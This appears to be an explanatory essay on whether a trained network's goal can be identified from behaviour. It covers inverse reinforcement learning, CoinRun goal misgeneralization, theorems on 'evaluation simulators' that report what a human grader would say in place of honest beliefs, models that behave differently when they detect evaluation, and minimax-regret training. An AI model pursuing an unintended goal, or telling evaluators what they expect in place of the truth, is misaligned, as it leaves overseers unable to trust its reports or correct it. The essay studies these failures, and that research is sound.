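# What formal models of goal identifiability miss about trained networks

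## What it means to identify a network's goal

A system's goal is identifiable when the available evidence, usually the system's behaviour in training, fits that goal and no other. Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent act optimally in a known environment and tries to deduce the reward it is maximising. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the basic obstacle, which is that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the behaviour observed in one fixed environment.

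AI safety researchers face a version of this problem. A developer who trains a neural network writes the reward but does not know what the network will do in situations that training did not cover. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, good behaviour in training cannot show which of them, if either, the network will pursue afterwards.

### Policies, rewards and objectives

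A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A reward function gives a number to each step the system takes, and the return adds those numbers up over a whole run, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

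An objective, or utility function, assigns a number to each outcome, and researchers model an agent as maximising that number. "Goal" is the everyday word for what this function expresses. In training, the reward function stands in for the designer's objective. Whether the trained system has an objective of its own is a separate question, but it is easy to confuse that objective with the designer's.

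The training distribution is the set of situations used in training, together with how often each comes up. A policy is optimal for an objective on that distribution if no other policy has a higher expected return there. Several policies can be optimal, and they may behave very differently in situations outside the distribution.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training typically starts from random weights. The developer's code runs the network on some examples, scores the outputs with a loss (lower is better), and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the whole set of weights and $\eta$ is the step size. This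 is repeated many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training for large AI systems. Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples; for a language model, the task is to predict the next stretch of a document. Post-training refines the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likewise explains that a text predictor becomes an assistant through optimisation, which adjusts its parameters until its responses better match what the developer prefers. No one writes an objective into the weights at any stage, and the reward only affects which way the weights move.

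### A corridor with a coin

In one example, a system moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from the left, one of which contains a coin. The system starts in cell 3, observes its own position and the coin's, and moves one cell left or right at each step. The run ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. During training, the coin is always in cell 5.

Now compare two objectives. "Reach the coin" pays 1 for entering the coin's cell, and "reach the right end" pays 1 for entering cell 5. With a discount of 0.9, walking straight to the right earns 0.9 under both, since the payment comes on the second move. A detour through cell 2 delays the payment to the fourth move and earns $0.9^3$, about 0.73, again under both. The objectives agree on the best policy, and they also agree on the score of every possible walk, because the coin's cell and the right end are the same cell. A million more training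 runs in this corridor would not separate them. Moving the coin to cell 1 separates them at once:

| Coin's position | Policy | Return for "reach the coin" | Return for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 (training) | Walk right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cell 5 (training) | Walk left | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 (new) | Walk right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cell 1 (new) | Walk left | 0.9 | 0 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly, gives the general definition. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if, on every training distribution, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ have the same set of optimal policies. No amount of behaviour observed on those distributions can distinguish the two objectives.

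Some differences between reward functions never affect optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh prove this for multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in tasks that never end, for adding a constant to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues subtler cases, such as adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where a run ends. Optimal behaviour can therefore identify a reward function only up to such differences, and the ambiguity that matters is between reward functions that would lead to different optimal behaviour in some new situation.

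The corridor also contains a complication that is easy to miss. An optimal policy in training goes right from cells 3 and 4 when the coin is in cell 5. What it does when the coin is in cell 1 is wide open. The system has a choice to make in cells 2, 3 and 4, so there are eight deterministic ways to fill in the missing part of the policy. Starting from cell 3, two of the eight walk to the coin and two walk to the right end. The other four shuttle back and forth between neighbouring cells for ever. All eight are compatible with perfect behaviour in training. To rule out the shuttling ones, one has to assume that the system will still act competently towards some destination after the coin has moved, and the training data do not supply that assumption. (Nor does the count reveal how likely training is to produce any of the eight.)

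An agent's hidden beliefs also make its goal harder to identify. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt consider an observer who cannot see the agent's internal model of the world. Two such models with the same utility can fit the same observed behaviour and still lead to opposite decisions in a new environment. So a surprising choice there may reflect an unexpected goal or an unexpected belief.

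### CoinRun

The corridor simplifies the experiment that did most to turn this worry into a research topic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, an arcade-style game with automatically generated levels. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. After training, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places.

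The network still ran and jumped competently. It generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

Memorisation does not explain this, because a player cannot get through thousands of different levels by replaying a fixed list of moves. The levels varied in almost every way, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers trained further networks with randomly placed coins in just 2% of the levels, the failure became much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. They also calculated how often a player that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the networks that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them, and "the network ignores the coin" is a slight overstatement.

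The 2% figure does not carry over even to similar games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games on the same pattern and varied the share of "distinguishing levels", where pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward. Under standard training, networks kept pursuing the wrong goal unless these levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Below those shares, the networks failed even though some training levels had penalised the wrong goal. These environments were not formally ambiguous, since an optimal policy would have had to pursue the right goal. But a policy that fails only on rare levels still collects nearly all the reward, and real training often stops there. Formal ambiguity makes it possible for a network to learn the wrong goal, but this can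 also happen without it.

The researchers describe the CoinRun network's goal as "go to the right-hand end", but other descriptions fit the training levels just as well. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, mentions "pick up the coin and go to the end" and "always travel to the right". A footnote adds that a network's parameters encode a policy, and that goals enter the account only through the guess that simple goals tend to go with simple policies.

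Langosco and colleagues tested one pair of candidates. Their training method produces two components on top of a shared network, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and running right all coincide in training, so the researchers made the wall permeable to separate the last two. If the actor had been heading for the place the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It ran on through the wall in all 114 trials. Inferring the network's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction, and it is hard to say which of the two components should count as holding the network's goal.

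### Goal misgeneralization

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. A network that performed well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. A network that freezes or flails in a new level has a capability failure instead, like the shuttling policies in the corridor.

To make "pursuit of a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system takes through the new environment. On one explanation the system is an agent with some objective $R$. The probability of the path is then an average over possible objectives, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

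$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The other explanation is that the system is a "device", a policy with no objective behind it, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the corresponding average over devices. By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the paths it takes there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

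The researchers tested the definition on made-up paths in a small grid. The probability of being agent-like was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. Both results are correct, but the grid has only a handful of actions and a short list of possible goals. The researchers acknowledge that for large environments, a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

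Other definitions require less of the system, or much more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behaves consistently with a different one. They explicitly say that the model need not represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be optimal for the training objective on every training distribution and optimal for some other objective on the new ones, where its policies do very badly on the training objective. The CoinRun network fits this definition only approximately at best, since it sometimes died or got stuck.

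The stricter definition supports theorems. It specifies exactly what counts as an objective, an optimal policy and an agent that fits the training data, so one can prove what an ambiguous environment fails to rule out. Gradient descent, however, produces one particular network by one particular route. Shah and colleagues note that when two settings of the weights both do well in training, the model's inductive biases (its tendency towards some solutions over others that fit equally well) and chance determine which one results.

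*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, assigns the two halves of the problem to different branches of mathematics. It places how much of an agent's goals one can recover from its behaviour under probability, and which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data under analysis and geometry. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask the practical version of the question, which is whether anyone who has the full history of an agent's training can predict what it will do in an environment it has never seen. A theorem about objectives, optimal policies and fitting sets does not mention that history. What does such a theorem tell us about a network produced by gradient descent?

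## The case for the formal models

Theorists who study goal identifiability argue that their proofs don't need to mention weights, gradients or internal representations. Suppose a developer claims that a system must have the intended goal because it behaved perfectly throughout training. To refute this, a theorist only has to show that another system could behave just as well in training and pursue something else afterwards. That system could be a neural network or a lookup table, since the developer cited only behaviour as evidence. In the corridor, the policy of always walking right is such a counterexample.

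### Why more behaviour does not help

Collecting more data of the same kind does not rescue the developer's argument, and neither does a cleverer analysis. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with two functions. Let $f$ turn a reward function into the data an observer would see, given unlimited observation, and let $g$ turn a reward function into whatever the observer wants to know. The data are sufficient exactly when

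$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In the corridor, $f$ gives optimal behaviour with the coin in cell 5, and $g$ gives optimal behaviour with the coin in cell 1. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" agree on $f$ and disagree on $g$, so the condition fails. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything an analyst computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. If an algorithm does seem to recover the goal from such data, the missing information came from an assumption built into the algorithm.

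A different kind of behavioural data may not help either. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one, because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this case with the "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$. $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and becomes more negative as the action gets worse, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent avoids bad actions. This agent's behaviour still cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy. The two corridor objectives produce the same policy while the coin stays in cell 5, because each walk earns the same return under both. Asking people to rank walks would not distinguish them either, for the same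 reason.

The same reasoning applies to tests of a finished model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that can tell when they are being evaluated, and argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour under evaluation but different behaviour elsewhere. Better tests can still make a model safer in the domains they cover. The limit holds only while behaviour is the only evidence, which is a reason to look for other evidence, such as the model's internals.

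### From diagrams to Lemma 1

Friedl and colleagues give the most explicit version of the argument. They mainly study honest reporting of beliefs, but their Lemma 1 applies to any training objective.

The formal models represent the system's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows that show what influences what. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables describe what the agent does, and a utility variable describes the score. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. In the running example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, receives a question, and gives an answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the score and the developers cannot directly reward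 correct answers about it.

A distributional shift replaces the probabilities of one or more variables and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. If the temperature readings had a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C in training, reports from a hotter country might have a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. Friedl and colleagues write $I_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the set of all such shifts on a diagram $\mathcal{M}$ and $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the set of all policies. They then define an agent as a map

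$$\Gamma : I_{\mathcal{M}} \to \Pi_{\mathcal{M}}$$

which assigns a policy to every shift. This is a much larger object than a policy. It is a complete list of the rules the system would follow in every version of its environment, and training exposes only a few entries.

An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the score still depends on the real weather. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

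The lemma rests on three definitions. Definitions 7 and 9 are the strict definitions of an ambiguous environment and of goal misgeneralization from the previous section, with $U$ for the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ for a rival. Definition 8 covers rivals that matter. $\tilde{U}$ "substantially diverges" from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. (Friedl and colleagues set no threshold for "very badly".)

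Lemma 1 starts from a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the strategy may output an agent that goal misgeneralises. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent $\Gamma_M$ that acts optimally for $\tilde{U}$ on every distribution, in training and outside it.
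2. On the training distributions, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ have the same optimal policies, so $\Gamma_M$ is optimal for $U$ there too.
3. $\Gamma_M$ is therefore one of the agents that training may output.
4. Since $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$, there is a distribution on which $\Gamma_M$ does very badly by $U$. It cannot be a training distribution, because $\Gamma_M$ is optimal for $U$ on all of those.

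In the corridor, $\Gamma_M$ walks right wherever the coin is.

Only step 3 mentions training, and it applies the indifference assumption, the premise that training may output any agent that fits the training data, with no preference among them. The rest of the proof shows that at least one of these agents is bad. Given the assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, so the lemma is very hard to attack on its logic, but it contains no information about training beyond that assumption.

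### "May" and "will"

The word "may" appears in both the premise and the conclusion, and is best read as describing what the developers cannot rule out. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may output either of them "for all the developers know". They also define the training algorithm as a map from an initial agent and a dataset to one trained agent, so only one agent can come out once both inputs are fixed.

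On this reading, the indifference assumption requires only that nobody knows gradient descent's tendencies well enough to exclude the bad agents. Gradient descent can still have tendencies, and it need not pick at random among the agents that fit. Critics reply that architecture and training method favour some agents over others, and that developers can learn which. If they can, the assumption fails and the lemma no longer applies. I think the lemma is most valuable for showing that, until then, a developer who infers the right goal from good training behaviour is relying on a further claim about what training selects, and has to defend that claim separately.

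The lemma is compatible with a one-in-a-million chance of the wrong goal and with a near certainty of it. Friedl and colleagues prove only that a guarantee is impossible, though the word "impossibility" in their title can suggest more. Their abstract also states the result for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, without mentioning indifference, which the theorem requires. Without that condition, a training method that reliably favoured honest agents for reasons unrelated to feedback would be a counterexample.

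Two further theorems in the same paper, both about an evaluator who scores an agent's answers, show the difference between "may" and "will". For example, an agent might learn to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. An honest agent reports what it believes about the code, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would say.

Suppose the engineer regularly overlooks a certain kind of bug during training, and the agent can learn this pattern. On those examples, the agent earns the reward by giving the engineer's verdict rather than the honest answer. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. This is a claim about what will happen rather than what may happen, and it does not use the indifference assumption, because honest agents no longer fit the training data. The fault lies in the reward, since the agent is pursuing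 exactly the objective that the developers rewarded. Random mistakes, which the agent cannot predict, need not have this effect.

If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code that training leaves out, honest agents and evaluation simulators earn the same reward on every training example. Theorem 5.2 then shows only that an indifferent strategy may output the simulator. Perfect training feedback therefore makes the simulator a possible outcome instead of a certain one, but the theorem does not give its probability.

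### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Lemma 1 leaves the agent's goal open and allows its beliefs about the world to be entirely correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines the opposite case, in which the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs.

The paper represents both the world and the agent's beliefs as structural causal models. In such a model, a function computes each variable from some of the other variables and from hidden random factors. Because the model contains functions as well as probabilities, one can replace a variable's function with a fixed value, leave the other functions alone, and work out what would happen if somebody forced the variable to take that value. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model. This model is a mathematical summary of the agent's choices, and the results hold for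 any cognitive architecture whose behaviour such a model can describe.

The main assumption is "grounding", which means that the agent has correct beliefs about the probabilities of every consequence of its decisions in the training environment. The observer has the same information. This generous assumption makes prediction easier.

The observer wants to know what the agent will do after a shift. For two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, the preference gap $\Delta_{d > d^*}$ is the expected utility of $d$ under the agent's model after the shift, minus that of $d^*$. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the data gives it lower expected utility than some alternative. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

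Theorem 1 gives an exact test for weak predictability when the shift forces a variable $Z$ to the value $z$. With utility $Y$ between 0 and 1, and no further information about the individual case, the test reduces to finding two decisions for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;-\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big) \;>\; 0.$$

The first term is the least utility $d$ could yield after the shift. It counts the utility observed when $Z$ was already $z$ and assumes zero otherwise. The bracket is the most utility $d^*$ could yield, assuming full utility whenever $Z$ had some other value. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if the worst case for $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$. If no pair of decisions passes this test, then for any two decisions there are two world models that fit all the data but rank the decisions in opposite orders.

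The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. $Z$ describes the patient's blood pressure, and $Y = 1$ is a good outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI is grounded, and someone now proposes to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. The table gives the outcomes under two world models, A and B:

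| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Training outcome: treatment 0 / 1 | Model A with $Z$ fixed at 1: treatment 0 / 1 | Model B with $Z$ fixed at 1: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

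Models A and B make the same predictions about everything that happens in training. But with the second drug, an AI that believes model A prefers treatment 1 by 0.6, while one that believes model B prefers treatment 0 by 0.4.

The bounds follow from the 40% of patients whose $Z$ was already 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so they contribute 0.4 to treatment 1's average and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The observer cannot tell from the data how the other 60% would respond with $Z$ fixed at 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them while treatment 0 works for all of them, and treatment 1's average minus treatment 0's is $0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$. In the worst case for treatment 0, the reverse difference is $0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$. Because both lower bounds are negative, an observer who knows the AI's exact goal still cannot rule out either treatment.

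More relevant experience would change this. If patients with $Z = 1$ had the same success rates but made up more than two thirds of the training population, the worst case for treatment 1 would beat the best case for treatment 0, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. A developer could therefore also use the theorem to rule out a dangerous decision.

Some questions about an AI cannot be answered by any amount of observed behaviour. If the AI knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Behaviour also cannot show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group.

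The paper also relaxes its assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), the bounds in the medical example widen from -0.4 and -0.8 to about -0.55 and -0.88. If the AI only approximately maximises utility, one decision must beat another by some margin before the observer can rule anything out.

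The example comes closer to Lemma 1 if the observer no longer knows the AI's goal. Suppose that the AI pursues its own notion of health, and that whenever the official measure is good, this notion is also satisfied with probability at least 0.9. The bounds become -0.64 and -0.82. With no known link between the two measures, both bounds fall to -1, the lowest possible value, and the observed behaviour provides no information about what the AI will choose. Someone studying a real network is usually uncertain about both its goal and its beliefs, and so is in a worse position than the observer in either set of theorems.

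### From a theorem to a training method

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that the formal models can help people train better systems. They compare two training objectives, prove that one permits goal misgeneralization and the other does not, and test both on the maze games described earlier.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected value, which is the average return over a fixed mix of training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the wrong goal can lower the return. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is still optimal on the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may stop at this policy. If the policy is then deployed on levels where pursuing the wrong goal always lowers the return by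 more than 0.5, its average return there is more than 0.5 below the best possible. The general theorem is that some policy that passes training misgeneralises if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ within which training stops.

The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best return possible there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

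where $\theta$ is the level and $V^R$ is expected return under the true goal $R$. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy's regret is greatest, and the policy learns to make that worst case as small as possible. A policy that ignores the cheese in a maze invites the adversary to move the cheese.

The proof of robustness is also short. The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one it encounters after training. If the policy observes only part of the level, the bound is weaker, because even the best policy may have some regret.

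This theorem is a claim about what will happen, because it covers every policy that meets the criterion. It therefore holds whichever of those policies training favours, and does not need the indifference assumption. It does not contradict Lemma 1, because the adversary removes the ambiguity by finding levels where the two goals require different behaviour. The developer does not need to know the wrong goal or the relevant levels in advance, but those levels must be available for training and the reward on them must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

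Their experiments used two kinds of adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible return on a level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which is feasible in a small maze, and also tried a practical substitute, the highest return achieved on that level so far.

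In the game where the cheese usually sits in a corner, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share that standard training needed. ACCEL with exact regret avoided misgeneralization in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In a game with cheese and a dish, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

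The theory also helped to separate two adversary objectives that sound alike, maximising the policy's regret and minimising its return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimising return permits goal misgeneralization, since the adversary can choose levels on which no policy can do well. When they tried this objective in the corner game, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's stored levels under most training mixes, and the networks did not learn to perform well even on ordinary levels.

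The regret-based methods also misgeneralised when they used the practical estimate of regret and distinguishing levels were rare enough. In a harder game with keys and chests, ACCEL with that estimate did worse than standard training, because networks seldom achieved a high return by chance and the estimates were misleading. Some trained networks failed to reach the cheese in certain positions. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The guarantee applies to minimax-regret policies, and current methods do not always find one.

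The theory does not account for one result from the game with the dish, in which the network's input repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese's position in one. When the researchers cut the dish to one channel, even standard training became fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. Adding channels made the network more likely to chase the dish. The mazes, rewards and optimal routes were the same in each case, so the expected-value theorem applied equally to all of them, yet the networks learned different goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they characterise the possibility of misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias".

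### What each result assumes

The four main results rely on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. The last row lists limits that the researchers acknowledge.

| Premise | Friedl and colleagues: Lemma 1 | *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*: Theorem 1 | Abdel Sadek and colleagues: expected value | Abdel Sadek and colleagues: minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
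| Explicit utility function | Yes, the wrong goal is one that the agent optimises everywhere | Yes, and the observer knows it | Only to score policies | Only to score policies |
| Optimal or near-optimal action | Optimal | Optimal by the agent's own beliefs | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in training | Within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret |
| Variables shared with the modeller | Yes | Yes | No model of the agent's beliefs | No model of the agent's beliefs |
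| Indifference | Yes | No training, but any world model that fits the data is possible | Yes, training may output any policy within $\varepsilon$ | No, the result covers every qualifying policy |
| No training history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledged limits | Agent and developers share one set of variables; the paper offers no solution | Grounding, exact optimality and a known goal may fail in practice | Shows possibility and does not model inductive bias | Needs distinguishing levels and correct rewards on them; current methods can miss the minimax policy |

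## The case that a trained network need not have an objective function

Lemma 1 describes an agent that optimises a utility function in every situation. Gradient descent produces a set of weights, and nothing guarantees that those weights contain a utility function. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that they probably don't, and that even if a network had an inner objective, it might reveal little about what the network does. This objection is separate from the paper's main target, which is the argument that training will probably produce a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. If a network has no objective, the question of which objective it learned may have no answer.

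### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Goal realists hold that goals are underlying causes of a system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue against a picture in which a network contains a "goal slot" and a "goal-achieving engine", and the engine would pursue a new goal placed in the slot just as well as the old one.

Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism. On their view, a trained network has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and an observer attributes a goal afterwards to summarise the resulting behaviour.

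Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with a frog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, when the dots in its habitat are usually flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about this, and attacked the theory of natural selection because selection could not settle it. Belrose and Pope reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that the frog has no goal with such precise content. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

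This reply removes the question of what the frog is "really" aiming at, but leaves open whether the frog will snap at a black pellet. Belrose and Pope accept in a footnote that a goal cannot change without behaviour changing in some possible scenario, so a reductionist can restate the dispute about the corridor as a question about what the network does when the coin is in cell 1. Much of the formal work still applies after this restatement. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use utility functions only to score policies, and their theorems hold whether or not the network has an objective.

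Reductionism removes the assumption that the network will head competently for some destination. Without that assumption, the corridor's four shuttling policies are no longer ruled out, so behaviour in new situations is harder to predict unless something else narrows the options. Belrose and Pope expect the training data to do this. They argue that if the data illustrate the pursuit of a goal, it will be useful to describe a network that models the data well as pursuing a similar goal. But the CoinRun levels illustrated "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" equally well, and Belrose and Pope list which learned patterns determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a major open problem.

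### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network contains an explicit scoring function and searches for options that score well, the function may still be a poor description of what the whole system does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

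Some made-up numbers show how this works. Say that 89.9% of the language model's proposals are ordinary surgery, which the classifier scores at 5%. Another 10% are surgery with extra checks, scored at 3%. One proposal in a thousand is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the classifier scores it at 0.1%. The chance that the system picks each kind of plan depends heavily on $N$:

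| Plans proposed ($N$) | Ordinary surgery | Surgery with extra checks | Clean and never operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row. With ten proposals, the system looks like a slightly cautious surgeon, but with 5,000 it has stopped treating patients. That isn't a good way to avoid lawsuits, since an untreated patient may well sue. The classifier learned from past plans, none of which consisted of cleaning a room indefinitely.

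Belrose and Pope add that a larger $N$ would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrator or hack the server that runs the classifier. Such plans are not especially likely to get an extreme score, because the classifier responds to whatever features separated safe plans from risky ones in its training data. Real inner search would be more sophisticated than picking the best of $N$ random proposals, but they expect the same dynamics from any method that uses an internal classifier's scores to select among internal computations.

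The example is a convincing argument against inferring a system's goal from the label on one of its parts. CoinRun is a real case, where the critic assigned the highest value to the end wall and the actor ran straight through it. Belrose and Pope go further under the heading "Inner goals would be irrelevant". But in the last row of the table, "picks the plan with the lowest classifier score" predicts the system's choice almost perfectly. Someone who had only watched the system at $N = 10$ would have predicted extra checks. Predicting the change requires knowing what the classifier rewards and what the language model tends to propose.

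### When a goal slot would pay for itself

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating a goal from the machinery for achieving it is inefficient, because the network has to store information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another, and it cannot specialise in the problems it actually faces.

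A rough count shows that this argument depends on how many destinations a system must reach. In a town with 100 places, each with four neighbours, a system that only ever travels to the station needs 99 stored moves, one for each other starting place. A system that can plan a route to anywhere needs a map with 400 entries and a search procedure, so the list of moves takes less storage when there is only one destination. Lists for all 100 destinations would need 9,900 entries, far more than the map.

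johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, makes the case that trained systems may learn general search for this kind of reason. One procedure that accepts many different problems can replace many specialised ones, and gradient descent tends to find solutions that are simple and broadly useful. End-to-end training does not rule out separate parts either. Evolution also shaped whole animals, and they have distinct organs.

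A search procedure whose goal can be swapped is more useful to a network when its training tasks involve many goals. A network that plays only CoinRun has little use for one, while a language model gets a new task with almost every prompt. However, nobody has a rigorous definition of general search, and it is unclear whether search is a compact solution in current architectures. Even if it is, the argument supports the presence of a search procedure more than the presence of any particular goal. A network that takes its goal from the prompt can plan well without having a lasting objective of its own.

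### Tasks that no reward can express

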